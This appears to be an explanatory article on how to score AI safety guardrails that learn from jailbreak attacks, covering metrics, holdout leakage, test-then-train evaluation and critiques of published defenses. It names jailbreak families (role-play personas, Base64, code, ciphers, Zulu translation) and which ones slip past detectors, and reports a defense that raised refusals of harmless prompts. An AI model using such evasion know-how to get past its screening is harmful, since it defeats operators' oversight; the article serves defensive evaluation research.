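# How to measure safety guardrails that learn from the attacks used to test them

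## What is an adaptive guardrail, and how is its robustness scored?

A guardrail is a classifier or a set of rules, separate from the main AI model, that screens the model's inputs or outputs and blocks the harmful ones. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents use guardrails in addition to the model's own safety training. Meta publishes a family of guardrail classifiers called Llama Guard, and OpenAI offers developers a similar moderation service. The simplest guardrails match keywords or text patterns. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, warns that these can fail against any technique that departs from the known patterns. Many newer guardrails are small language models that read a prompt and label it safe or unsafe. Because the guardrail is small and separate, its developers can change it without retraining the much larger main model.

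A jailbreak is an input written to make a model give help that it should refuse. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) mentions very long prompts and odd capitalization among the tricks that work, and other attackers hide the request in a role-play scene, program code or a cipher. Jailbreaks tend to come in attack families, whose members share one technique or template and differ mainly in the harmful request. For example, a role-play script that gets past a model's refusals can carry a question about explosives or one about fraud.

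A guardrail that blocks an unsafe request in plain English may miss the same request in another form. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave a version of Llama Guard 100 unsafe requests in plain English, and it blocked 72% of them. They then put the same requests into three jailbreaks, which changed only their form. The guardrail blocked 50% when a template called SmartGPT split each request into fragments for the model to join up, 20% when the request was inside program code, and 12% when it was encoded in Base64, a standard way of writing text as letters and digits.

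Later releases fix some of these weaknesses but not others. In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) found that Llama Guard 4 caught every Base64 attack in their test but only 49% of attacks that used AIM, a template that has long been public and instructs the model to play an unrestricted persona.

### Why and how guardrails keep learning

According to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), developers can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but researchers keep finding new ones. Gleave's organization, the nonprofit FAR.AI, has estimated how much keeping defenses up to date raises the cost of an attack. In July 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported tests of four leading models for universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a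 domain. An attacker could find one that worked in every domain on Grok 4.5 for about $58. FAR.AI found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000. Every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack that already has a defense.

An adaptive guardrail is one whose weights (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), rules or memory change in response to attacks it encounters after release. If nobody can build a guardrail that stops all future attacks, the next best thing may be one that adapts quickly to new ones. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) argued early on that developers should watch for new jailbreaks and block the whole class after seeing a handful of examples. Developers have built adaptive guardrails in three main ways.

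- **Updating weights on detected attacks.** The guardrail flags prompts that look unlike its training data and takes a small training step on them, as in the AdaptiveGuard system of Yang and colleagues.
- **Storing rules or past attacks in a memory.** The classifier itself stays fixed and consults a growing store, which holds traces of earlier attacks in the system of Leng, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Immunity Memory-Based Jailbreak Detection*, and written rules distilled from users' reports of mistakes in that of Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *LiSA*.
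- **Retraining at intervals on data generated from confirmed failures.** Staff confirm that a new kind of attack is getting through, a language model writes thousands of similar examples, and the developers train a new version on them, as the security company Sangfor does in the account of Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*.

Some guardrails update themselves without human oversight, while others require a person to review changes. In *Persona Guardrail* (2026), new attacks and errors only trigger an investigation, and the component that proposes a new rule cannot approve it.

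### The usual scores

Nearly all published scores for guardrails come from four counts. Suppose a test consists of 200 attacks and 800 harmless prompts, with these results:

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless prompts | 40 | 760 | 800 |

The **defense success rate** is the share of attacks that the guardrail blocks. Blocking 180 out of 200 attacks gives a rate of 90%. Statisticians call this **recall**.

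The **attack success rate** is the share of attack attempts that get a harmful answer, so lower is safer. If 20 of 200 attacks get past the guardrail and the model answers them all, the rate is 10%. But if the model's own safety training makes it refuse 8 of those 20, the rate drops to 6%, although the guardrail blocked no more attacks. The attack success rate and the share of attacks the guardrail blocks add up to 100% only when every attack that passes the guardrail succeeds. Anthropic reported that, of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model with no guardrail and 4.4% succeeded with one. The fair measure of what the guardrail added is the fall from 86% to 4.4%, since the model alone already stopped 14%.

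The **false positive rate** is the share of harmless prompts that the guardrail wrongly blocks, here 40 out of 800, or 5%. **Precision** is the share of blocked prompts that really were attacks: 180 out of 220, or about 82%. **F1** combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, F1 is about 86%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a guardrail must do well on both to get a high F1.

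A guardrail that blocks every prompt has a defense success rate of 100% and an attack success rate of zero, but it is useless because its false positive rate is also 100%. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) concludes that a reduction in attack success means nothing unless we also know how much it raises false positives.

The F1 score of a guardrail that blocks everything depends on the mix of prompts. It is only 33% on the test above, but would be 89% on a test with 800 attacks and 200 harmless prompts, even though the guardrail is just as useless.

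Ming and colleagues found that the starting version of their guardrail caught 97% of attacks in a test of role-play jailbreaks but wrongly blocked 67% of harmless prompts, and its F1 was still 84%. These figures imply that the test set had about two attacks for every harmless prompt, so blocking everything would have scored about 80%. If the same guardrail met ten harmless prompts for every attack, which is probably still a much higher share of attacks than in ordinary traffic, its F1 would be about 22%. F1 is hard to interpret without knowing the ratio of attacks to harmless prompts, while the false positive rate doesn't depend on that ratio.

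False positives are a particular concern for a guardrail that learns from attacks, because it can also learn to flag harmless content. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested a detector on web pages with pop-ups that carry instructions aimed at an AI agent using the page. Before any adaptation, the pop-ups compromised one agent in 91.5% of runs and another in 87.0%, despite the detector. After the researchers trained the detector further on their attack pages, both figures fell to zero. But on similar pages with legitimate notices in the pop-ups, false alarms rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for the first agent and 76.7% for the second. The detector seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general more than to recognize attacks.

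Harmless prompts that closely resemble the attacks are also a harder test than a random sample of everyday traffic. Anthropic reported that its guardrail raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 everyday conversations. That figure reflects what ordinary users would notice, but it is less informative about people whose legitimate work looks like an attack, such as chemistry teachers.

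### Why a holdout normally gives a fair estimate

A guardrail learns from examples called training data. Its score on those examples is a poor guide to how it will perform on new ones, because a guardrail that only memorized the training data would get every example right and might still miss the next attack. Developers therefore keep some data, called the holdout, out of training and use it only to estimate performance on new data.

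A holdout gives a fair estimate when its prompts are a random sample of the kind of prompt the claim is about and nothing about the guardrail depends on which prompts were sampled. If the guardrail would block a share p of future attacks of that kind, it will on average block the same share of the holdout, and any difference in a single test is due to chance. With n independent attacks, the typical size of that difference is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a guardrail that blocks 90% of attacks, a holdout of 200 gives a typical error of about 2 percentage points, so the measured score will fall within roughly 4 points of the true rate 19 times out of 20. With 50 attacks, the margin is about 8 points.

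Attack families complicate the first condition. If a developer splits all available jailbreaks at random, nearly every attack in the holdout will have close relatives in the training data. The score then measures how well the guardrail stops more attacks from familiar families. That is worth measuring, but it is an easier task than stopping an attack from an unfamiliar family. *Persona Guardrail* deals with this by keeping near-duplicates, and all variants from one attack campaign, on the same side of the split.

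Peng and colleagues let guardrails learn from one example of each of six attack strategies, then tested them on two holdouts, neither of which reused a harmful request from the training set. The first holdout used the same strategies, and their best method cut attack success by a factor of more than 240. The second used altered versions of the strategies, such as Morse code where the training examples had used a Caesar cipher or character codes, and the factor was still more than 15. The first result is a fair estimate of robustness to new requests that use known strategies, and the second is a fair estimate of robustness to variants of those strategies.

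### When the test becomes training data

An adaptive guardrail puts the second condition at risk. With a fixed guardrail, developers can keep the holdout back until training is finished, then score once. An adaptive guardrail also learns from the test prompts during the test, unless someone switches learning off.

An extreme example is a guardrail that initially stops no attacks but learns any template perfectly from one example. In a test of 200 attacks, 50 from each of four families, it misses the first attack in each family and blocks the other 196, for a defense success rate of 98%. That score is an accurate record of the test. It slightly underestimates how well the guardrail will do against more attacks from those four families, but it overestimates by 98 points how well it will do against a new kind of attack, because the guardrail missed the first attack in every family. Inflation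 is the reported score minus the score on fresh data of the kind the claim is about, so in this example it ranges from about zero to 98 points depending on the claim.

Real systems fall between these extremes. Chang and colleagues built a guardrail with one check on the user's prompt and another on the model's answer. When an attack gets past the first check but the second catches it, the guardrail stores the prompt, and it compares later prompts with the most similar ones in the store. Starting with an empty store, it went from detecting 3.3% of attacks to detecting 80% after about 90 attack prompts on average. The guardrail learned quickly, as its designers intended, but the rise from 3.3% to 80% doesn't measure how much of the gain would carry over to an attack family with no examples in the store.

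Switching the learning off for the test avoids this, but the test then doesn't measure the ability that makes the guardrail adaptive. Anthropic did this in February 2025, when it invited the public to attack its guardrail for a week and left the classifiers unchanged throughout. By Anthropic's count, four of the 339 participants got past all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic noted that in real use it could watch for users who kept triggering the classifiers and update the classifiers in response.

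Even when a guardrail learns nothing during a test, its developers can use the results to shape the next version. They may run a benchmark, train the guardrail on new examples that resemble the attacks that got through, and run the same benchmark again. Or they may train several versions and release whichever scores best. Both are sensible ways to improve a product, and the new version may well be better against attacks that nobody has tried yet. But because the benchmark helped shape the guardrail, the score can rise faster than the guardrail improves, even if nobody copied a test prompt into the training data.

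## What should a score for a changing defense measure?

Whether a score is inflated depends on the claim it is meant to support, so a tester has to choose the claim first. A score for a guardrail that changes during the test could support several. Suppose an adaptive guardrail faces 500 attacks, 100 from each of five families. It misses the first five attacks in each family, learns from them, and blocks the other 95. Every attack it misses succeeds.

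The tester can correctly report three different attack success rates. Running all 500 attacks again at the end gives 0%, because none succeeds. Counting the attacks that succeeded when first run gives 5% (25 of 500). Counting only the first attack in each family gives 100% (five of five).

### Four quantities that people call robustness

| Quantity | Attack success rate in the example | Claim it can support |
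|---|---|---|
| Performance on attacks the guardrail has already learned from | 0% | How well the guardrail blocks repeats of those attacks |
| Average performance over the stream | 5% | What share of attacks got through during that period |
| Performance of today's version on new prompts from known families | 0% | How well the guardrail will stop further attacks that use those techniques |
| First-contact performance on new families | 100% | How well the guardrail will stop a technique it has never met |

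A guardrail's performance on attacks it has already learned from is the weakest evidence of how it will perform in the future, since a guardrail that blocked only exact repeats of those attacks would get a perfect score. But measuring it still helps detect forgetting, because systems don't always keep what they have learned. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is One Score Enough?*, tested language models with memories that grow as they work through a series of tasks such as coding and mathematics. Right after a system stored a task and the feedback on it, its accuracy on that same task often rose by less than 5 percentage points and sometimes fell. The systems also tended to lose more of their earlier gains as they made further updates.

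To test the claim about known families, the tester needs new prompts that use techniques the guardrail has already learned from. Yang and colleagues scored their guardrail after each update on 50 such prompts per attack, and Ming and colleagues removed the examples that seeded each update before drawing a test set. In the five-family example, the score on new prompts is 0%, the same as rescoring, but only because the imaginary guardrail learns techniques rather than wordings. For the guardrail that stores exact text, rescoring would still give 0%, but new prompts from the same families would give 100%.

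The first-contact score measures how well a guardrail handles an attack family before it has learned from any attack in that family. Each copy of a guardrail can be scored this way only once per family, because afterwards the family is no longer new to it. The tester also has to decide how different a technique must be to count as a new family. If Morse code counts as new to a guardrail that has learned from a Caesar cipher, the first-contact score will probably be better than it would be for a technique unrelated to ciphers.

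### Three orders of testing

The order of learning and scoring largely determines which quantity the tester gets. Let x₁ to xₙ be the prompts in the stream, and let gₜ be the version of the guardrail that exists after it has learned from the first t of them. The starting version is g₀. The error ℓ(g, x) is 1 if version g gets prompt x wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Finally, let z₁ to zₘ be m prompts that the guardrail never learns from. The three possible averages are:

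Scoring after learning = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(gₙ, xₜ)

Test-then-train = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(gₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Frozen snapshot = (1/m) × Σ ℓ(gₙ, zⱼ)

Σ adds up the errors over all the prompts. Summing over only the attacks gives an attack success rate like the ones above, and summing over only the harmless prompts gives the false positive rate.

**Scoring after learning** tests the final version of a defense only on attacks it has already learned from. A milder form of this problem can arise when a system gets several attempts at a prompt. In tests by Dong and colleagues, one memory method scored 53.6% on a series of engineering questions with a single attempt at each, and 67.2% when it could reflect and try again. On held-out questions, the version with repeated attempts lost its advantage, scoring 54.2% compared with 58.3% for the single-attempt version.

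**Test-then-train evaluation** scores the guardrail on each prompt before the guardrail learns from it. Statisticians also call it prequential evaluation, short for "predictive sequential". It uses every prompt for both testing and training, without testing any version on a prompt it has already learned from.

**A frozen snapshot** is a saved copy of the guardrail with learning switched off. The test prompts determine which quantity it measures. In the five-family example, a snapshot from the end of the stream would let through 0% of new attacks from the five families and, if it needs five examples of any new technique before blocking it, 100% of attacks from a sixth. Testers can also take snapshots during the stream. *ManimAgent* (2026), which describes an agent for visual education, scored copies of the agent's memory from four points in its development on one fixed set of tasks. Because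 the tasks stayed the same, easier tasks could not explain a change in the score.

The choice of order can change the conclusion. With G-Memory, one of the memory methods that Dong and colleagues tested, the model's accuracy over a stream of programming-interface tasks was 80.8%, compared with 64.5% without a memory. On held-out tasks of the same kind, accuracy was 67.5% with the final memory and 67.8% without one. The held-out results give no evidence that the memory helped the model with such tasks in general, so the stream average alone would be misleading.

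### When the stream average is a fair estimate

*Beating the Hold-Out* (Blum, Kalai and Langford, 1999) studied test-then-train evaluation under the name "progressive validation". The method starts with a model and a holdout of m examples. It tests the model on the first example, adds that example to the training data, retrains the model, tests it on the second, and so on. Although a model should normally not learn from its holdout, the paper proved that the resulting score is, in a specific sense, as trustworthy as a score on a holdout that the model never learns from.

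The proof uses the fact that version gₜ₋₁ depends on all the earlier prompts but not on xₜ. If xₜ is an independent draw from a fixed distribution, the probability that gₜ₋₁ gets it wrong is exactly that version's true error rate on that distribution. Each outcome will differ from the true rate by chance, but the expected difference is zero at every step, whatever happened earlier, so the differences largely cancel over many steps.

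With progressive validation on m examples, the probability that the measured error falls short of the true error by more than ε is at most e^(−2ε²m), the same bound as for an ordinary holdout of m fresh examples. With 500 prompts, there is at most a 5% chance that the true error is more than about 5.5 percentage points above the measured one. The method also uses data efficiently, which matters when there are few confirmed examples of a new attack. In a small simulation by Blum and colleagues, progressive validation on 15 examples gave both a better model and a better estimate than an ordinary holdout did with 19.

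But the "true error" here is the average over all the versions that existed during the test. Blum and colleagues formalize this as the error of a composite model that picks one of the versions at random for each new example. Companies deploy the latest version instead, and the average may be a poor estimate of its error. If learning has helped, the latest version is probably better than the average, which is why Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2012), in *On evaluating stream learning algorithms*, call the full-stream average pessimistic. The average can also be far too optimistic. If the last update accidentally disables the guardrail, the average stays the same, because no prompt arrives afterwards to reveal the fault.

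A line of work called online-to-batch conversion deals with this gap. Its aim is to turn a run of a learning system into one fixed model with a known error. Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile, in *On the Generalization Ability of On-line Learning Algorithms*, first prove a bound much like the one for progressive validation. For errors between 0 and 1 and independent draws from one distribution, with probability at least 1 − δ:

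average true error of the versions ≤ stream average + √((2/n) × ln(1/δ))

If the average version has a true error of 5%, at least one version must have an error of 5% or less. To find one, their method scores each version on the prompts that came after it in the stream, adds a penalty that is larger when there are fewer of those prompts, and picks the version with the lowest total. The newest versions get the largest penalties because hardly any prompts remain to test them on. A company that wants to ship the newest version, as it normally will, needs fresh prompts to score it with.

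### What fails when attacks arrive in families

Both results assume that each prompt is drawn independently from the same distribution. Attacks that arrive in families violate this assumption. When a jailbreak template becomes popular, the next attack is likely to reuse the template that the guardrail has just learned from the last one.

Suppose the families in the five-family example arrive one after another, in blocks of 100. The test-then-train average is then 5%, but the true error, averaged over every version of the guardrail that existed during the test, is 41%. A version's true error is how often it would fail on an attack drawn at random from all five families. Most versions from the first block have learned one family and would miss the other four, so they fail on 80% of these attacks. Most versions from the second block fail on 60%, and so on down to zero in the last block.

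If the tester shuffles the 500 attacks first, the test-then-train average is still 5%, but it is now correct because the average version of the defense would fail on about 5% of attacks from the five-family mix. Shuffling makes the average valid by making each prompt close to an independent draw from that mix. The average still can't support a claim about a sixth family, because the prompts come from only five.

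Shuffling also changes how the guardrail's progress looks on a graph. In the shuffled stream, about 25 of the first 100 attacks succeed and almost none do after that, so the running average falls from 25% to 5% and the guardrail appears to have become robust. In the stream with blocks, the guardrail fails five times in a row whenever a new family starts, including the last, so a reader of that graph would expect five more failures from the next family.

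*The Generalization Ability of Online Algorithms for Dependent Data* (Agarwal and Duchi, 2011) gives a minimal example of the same failure. Each item in a stream is +1 or −1. With probability p the process draws a new value at random, and otherwise it repeats the previous one. Both values are equally common in the long run, so any fixed guess is right half the time. Because values tend to repeat, a learner that always guesses the most recent value is right with probability 1 − p/2, which is 95% if p is 0.1. But if we freeze that learner and test it on items from much later, it makes one fixed guess and is right half the time.

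Something similar happened in research on image recognition. Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, used a stream of photographs of 10,788 landmarks, in which successive pictures often show the same place. A "blind" classifier that ignored the pictures and repeated the previous correct answer scored 50%, while random guessing would score 0.01%. They also built a classifier that did use the pictures and concentrated on the latest ones. Its test-then-train accuracy was 82%, far above that of the best published method, but at the end of the stream it recognized only 5% of test pictures drawn from the whole period.

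A guardrail benchmark could have the same weakness. If it alternates blocks of 100 attacks with blocks of 100 harmless prompts, and reveals the correct label after each prompt, a rule that gives every prompt the previous one's correct label will be right about 99% of the time without using the text of any prompt.

Hammoud and colleagues propose scoring each version on items further ahead in the stream. They choose the shortest gap at which the blind classifier does no better than chance, because over a longer gap the data would also drift away from what the classifier had learned. Under this scoring, methods that retained old information well scored higher than methods that had adapted to the latest items. In the five-family stream with blocks, a prompt 100 places ahead would always come from a family that the version had not met, and the attack success rate would be 100%. A gap longer than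 the typical run of one template therefore brings a stream average close to a first-contact score, provided that old families don't come back.

Agarwal and Duchi prove a guarantee that doesn't require full independence. It holds for a class of smooth error measures under two main conditions. The dependence between items must fade, so that an item τ steps ahead is nearly a fresh draw from a long-run distribution, and the learner must change only a little at each step. With this guarantee, n prompts are worth only roughly n/τ independent ones.

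I think these conditions fit adaptive guardrails badly. A guardrail that blocks a whole family of attacks after seeing a few examples changes abruptly by design. And if people keep inventing techniques, there may be no settled long-run distribution to draw from.

The loss of sample size matters even where the conditions hold. A stream of 500 prompts in five blocks is closer to five observations than to 500. For a claim about new families, the sample size is the number of families. Even if the five were a random sample of all future families, a guardrail that missed all five on first contact could still, at the usual 95% confidence level, catch as many as 45% of new families on first contact.

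### The case for stream averages

Repeated attacks sometimes belong in the test. If hundreds of people copy a jailbreak from the same web page, a guardrail that blocks it from the sixth attempt onward protects against nearly all of them. An operator who wants to know what share of last month's attacks succeeded needs the stream average, and a first-contact score of 100% would be misleading. Gama and colleagues argue that a fixed holdout also has a problem, because the data may change until the holdout no longer resembles the inputs the system receives.

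The test-then-train attack success rate is informative to the extent that the test stream resembles real traffic. The most obvious possible difference is family size, the number of harmful requests that share a template. If a guardrail misses the first k attacks in each family of size s and blocks the rest, its attack success rate is k/s. With k = 5, the same guardrail scores 50% on families of ten prompts, 5% on families of 100, and 0.5% on families of 1,000. Whoever chooses how many requests to put into each template therefore changes the score, often without meaning to. Real attackers may also abandon a template once it stops working, which would make real families smaller than those in a benchmark.

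The score should also account for the delay before each update. Test-then-train evaluation usually lets the system learn right after each prompt, but a company may need hours or days to confirm an attack and release an update. If the guardrail still needs five examples, but another 20 attacks from the family arrive before the update is released, then the average attack success rate over 100 attacks is 25% instead of 5%.

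In real use, there are also prompts whose correct label nobody knows. Gama and colleagues point out that a tester can compute the average from only the items whose labels are known. This is risky for a guardrail because, if the operator learns about attacks mainly through a second safety check or users' reports, the average will leave out the attacks that nobody noticed, all of which are failures.

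Even a faithful stream average can be slow to reflect a change, because old results still count. Gama and colleagues simulated streams in which the underlying pattern changed abruptly, and used an alarm on the error rate to detect the change. When they averaged the error rate over the full history, the alarm missed the change in seven of eight combinations of stream and learning method, and took about 19,700 further examples to detect it in the eighth. When they gave older results steadily less weight, the alarm took about 840 examples in that case. Averaging over a sliding window of recent prompts has a similar effect, but a short window makes the estimate noisier. Gama and colleagues calculate that a window of 1,000 examples leaves a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and that reducing it to 1 point takes 10,000 examples.

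Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, a survey of AI agents that improve themselves, treat task order as part of a benchmark's design because performance on each task depends on what came before it. They conclude that gains are hard to compare across studies that differ in task order or feedback, and suggest reporting each system's score alongside its gain over the same system before any learning. When comparing guardrails, family size and the delay before each update should also be held equal. Two guardrails with stream averages of 5% and 50% may be equally good if one faced ten times as many attacks per family as the other.

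## How have guardrails that learn during the test been evaluated?

Most published tests of adaptive guardrails measure how well a guardrail stops further prompts from attack families it has already learned from, and some do this carefully. Few measure how well it stops the first prompts from a new family. Several also omit a detail readers need to interpret the score, such as the length of the attack stream or what the guardrail's memory held at the start.

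### AdaptiveGuard: a fresh test after every update

AdaptiveGuard, by Yang and colleagues, is a small classifier built on GPT-2, a language model with 137 million parameters. It learns when a detector flags a prompt as unusual. The detector represents each prompt as a list of numbers taken from inside the model and measures its distance from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe prompt in the training data. It flags the prompt if the distance to the nearer average is larger than it was for 99% of the training prompts. The guardrail then takes a small training step on that prompt.

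Yang and colleagues made 1,050 prompts by applying ten attacks to each of 105 harmful requests. The attacks included role-play templates, ciphers, program code and translation into Zulu. For each attack, they set aside 50 prompts for testing and fed the others to the guardrail one at a time. They recorded its verdict on each prompt before letting it learn from that prompt. After every update they scored the guardrail on the 50 test prompts, and they reset it before starting the next attack.

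This procedure combines test-then-train evaluation with a series of frozen snapshots, and the published scores come from the snapshots. AdaptiveGuard reached its best score after a median of two updates (range 2 to 38, depending on the attack). Llama Guard, updated in the same way, needed a median of four. In another experiment, a single copy of AdaptiveGuard learned all ten attacks in sequence without a reset. It blocked 100% of the test prompts, and a variant that stopped training early blocked 98% on average.

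This is good evidence of how well a guardrail blocks attack families it has already seen. If it blocks 50 out of 50 new prompts that use a template, its true success rate on that template is at least 94%, with 95% confidence. Unlike a stream average, the score also doesn't depend on how many attacks the researchers chose to send. But the learning and test prompts came from the same ten attacks, so the 98% and 100% scores don't show how well a guardrail would block a different attack.

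The test also has three limits that affect what the scores mean for those ten attacks.

**The stream contained only attacks that the detector had caught.** The detector flagged 992 of the 1,050 prompts, and Yang and colleagues drew both the learning prompts and the test prompts from those 992. In real use, the guardrail would learn nothing from the other 58 but would still have to block similar prompts. If it missed all 58, its success rate over the full set would be at most 94%. This correction is small, but it would be much larger for attacks that are harder to notice. These ten attacks were probably easy to notice, because the guardrail learned what ordinary traffic looks like from prompts shorter than 100 characters, and many jailbreak templates are far longer.

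**One variant used test results to decide when to stop training.** The 98% comes from a run in which training on each attack ended once the guardrail blocked 95% of that attack's test prompts. The same prompts were also used to score the guardrail, which can inflate the result. Any inflation is probably small, since the guardrail reached 100% when training continued.

In that run, the guardrail ended at 86% on Base64 and 92% on Zulu, although it should have kept training on each until it reached 95% or ran out of prompts. When it trained on all the prompts, it reached 100% on both. Yang and colleagues suggest that these two attacks take more training steps to learn, but that doesn't explain why training stopped below 95%. They may have taken the final scores after all ten attacks, when later updates had undone some of the earlier learning. That would matter because they cite this experiment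 as evidence that the guardrail remembers old attacks, but the procedure they describe scores each attack only during its own turn.

**No harmless prompt in the test appeared in an attack format.** A guardrail that blocked everything written in Base64 or Zulu would have scored 100% on those attacks. Blocking every use of a template that tells the model to play an unrestricted persona may do little harm, because the template has few legitimate uses, but blocking every prompt in Zulu would shut out the people who speak it. This could happen because the detector measures whether a prompt is unusual, not whether it is harmful, and Yang and colleagues describe no step that checks the difference. Every flagged prompt in their stream was an attack, so treating unusual prompts as harmful was always correct.

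The evaluation also included 640 unsafe and 314 safe prompts in plain English. F1 on these prompts stayed at about 85% throughout the updates, moving by at most 0.4 points, so learning new attacks did not disturb the guardrail's existing behavior much. However, if unsafe prompts count as the positives, as is usual, a guardrail that blocked every prompt in this set would have an F1 of 80%. One variant, in which the updates changed all the weights instead of a small subset, blocked 100% of attacks and had an F1 of 80.0% on the plain prompts, almost exactly what a guardrail that blocks everything would score. A false positive rate would show whether this variant blocked everything, but the published results for these prompts include only F1.

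### A retest with attacks that look ordinary

Ming and colleagues built the Sangfor system and retested AdaptiveGuard as a rival to it, so they had an interest in the outcome. But their test was harder in useful ways, because it used prompts mostly from real traffic, included harmless prompts close to the boundary with harmful ones, and covered new kinds of harmful content as well as new jailbreaks. They also released the test sets.

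Three of the six threats were jailbreak techniques: rewriting requests in classical Chinese, role-play, and mathematical notation. The other three were kinds of harmful content that needed no jailbreak: false claims about which country a place belongs to, dangerous safety advice, and help with gambling.

AdaptiveGuard's detector flagged nothing in the tests on false territorial claims and dangerous advice, so the guardrail never updated. Its F1 was 18.8% on the territorial claims and 70.1% on the advice, while blocking every prompt would have scored about 69% and 82%. One harmful example is a question about hot pot that assumes Chongqing, a city in China, belongs to South Korea. The question's form is ordinary, and Yang and colleagues built their detector to notice unusual forms, so this failure is outside its intended task. Still, an operator who relied on the detector would get no warning,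 and the original test could not have revealed the problem because every attack in it had an unusual form.

For the other four threats, the detector flagged between 20% and 60% of the prompts that Ming and colleagues had prepared for training. They trained AdaptiveGuard on all of them anyway, to give it the best chance, and it reached an F1 between 86.4% and 94.5%. Those scores measure what its training step can achieve after somebody else has found and labeled the attacks. Each batch had about 4,000 prompts, so the scores don't test the finding that two examples are often enough.

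The 60% figure also suggests that some unusual prompts were harmless. About half of each batch was harmless, so if the detector flagged 60% of a batch, at least about one in six of the flagged prompts must have been harmless. A guardrail that treated every flagged prompt as an attack would have learned from those wrong labels. The true share could be much higher, but Ming and colleagues don't report how many of the flagged prompts were attacks.

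In one respect the retest supports the original result. The ten attacks that Yang and colleagues used included a nested role-play, in which the model writes a story whose characters write stories of their own. Ming and colleagues had 529 published examples of this attack, and AdaptiveGuard caught about 98% of them after its update on role-play jailbreaks. (They report an F1 of 98.9%, and the set contains only attacks.)

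### Rules learned from one attack family at a time

Hu and Hooi (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, store written rules and leave the main model's weights unchanged. When a prompt arrives, a language model labels its form, such as nested role-play, and looks up at most two stored rules that match. If a rule applies, the system decides whether to refuse. After each answer, the same language model rates how harmful the answer was from 1 to 10. If the rating is 7 or more, the system counts the attack as successful and writes a new rule. The rule describes the attack's form but not its topic, so that a rule learned from a question about hacking can also stop a question about firearms.

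Hu and Hooi tested four attack families: nested role-play, requests hidden in program code, requests rewritten inside another task, and requests with the text reversed. For each family, they started with an empty memory and sent the prompts in a fixed order. A rule could affect only the prompts after the one that produced it, and attacks that got through before the system had learned anything counted as successes for the attacker. This is a proper test-then-train evaluation, and it rules out the most obvious form of leakage. They used a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, to score the answers, so the system did not learn from the judge that graded it.

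The defense cut the success rate of requests hidden in code from 57.0% to 1.4% on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Across all four families and three models, the rates with the defense ranged from 0.1% to 3.5%. Hu and Hooi also plotted the results for one of the models, Gemini 3 Flash, in batches of 20. The attack success rate was near zero for every family from the second batch onward.

The plot is more informative than the 1.4% figure, whose meaning depends on how long the stream was. The plot supports the claim that the system needs at most about 20 prompts from a family, and perhaps far fewer, to block nearly all the rest.

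### How stream length changes the score

Hu and Hooi don't state the length of their streams. They took the harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection of 520, so a stream may have contained 520 prompts. In that case 1.4% corresponds to about seven successful attacks. If the system let through seven attacks while it was learning and none afterward, its reported attack success rate would depend on the stream as follows:

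| Prompts in the stream | Attack success rate with seven successes |
|---|---|
| 20 | 35% |
| 50 | 14% |
| 100 | 7% |
| 520 | 1.3% |
| 5,000 | 0.1% |

An operator who faces a family of 20 attacks should expect something like the top row, and the 1.4% doesn't show that. However, the seven successes may not all have come early in the stream. Hu and Hooi plotted the batches only for Gemini, so the published results don't show when the attacks on Qwen succeeded.

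On Gemini, the success rate for nested role-play fell from 25.7% to 0.1%, one of the lowest rates in the results. One pass through AdvBench could not produce that figure, because a single success in 520 attempts is already 0.19%. The figure is also surprisingly low for a system that starts with no rules. If a quarter of these attacks succeed without a defense, about five of the first 20 should succeed before the system has rules to apply, and five out of 520 is 1.0%. The rate could be lower if each new rule took effect immediately, within the batch, but the system would still normally need one successful attack to learn from. Averaging over several runs might explain part of the discrepancy, though Hu and Hooi mention no repeated runs.

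Readers can't convert these percentages into a count of attacks that got through, because the numbers of prompts and successes haven't been published. The count would be more useful than the percentages because it would still apply to a stream of a different length.

Each family was also sent separately, starting with an empty memory, so the results don't show whether rules learned from old families help or hinder the guardrail against a new one. Hu and Hooi could have tested this, because they built a memory with rules from all four families for another experiment. Testing each family against the rules from the other three would have given four first-contact scores.

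A low attack success rate also does not show that the memory is responsible for it. When Hu and Hooi stopped the system from adding rules, attacks that hid requests in code succeeded much more often on both models they tried, which is some evidence that the memory lowers the rate. But they also tested AegisLLM, a defense made of several cooperating language models that remembers nothing between requests, and it did about as well. On Qwen2.5-7B, its attack success rates for the same four families ranged from 1% to 4% and averaged 2.0%, compared with a range of 0.4% to 3.5% and an average of 1.6% for the system with a memory. Every attack within a stream used the same technique, a condition in which a memory should help most.

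### Harmless prompts and combined attacks

Hu and Hooi tested whether the rules lead to needless refusals, using the safe prompts from XSTest, which are harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a process on a computer. The system refused 3.6% of them with an empty memory, the same share as the model alone, and 9.6% with rules from all four attack families in memory.

This result contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that over-refusal does not increase as the memory grows. Hu and Hooi attribute the rise to the step that labels each prompt rather than to the memory, because that step sometimes mistakes a harmless phrase for an attack. But the labeling step was also running when the memory was empty, and it caused no extra refusals then. Its mistakes started to matter once the memory held rules for them to trigger. Two measurements are too few to show whether refusals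 would keep rising as the system met more families.

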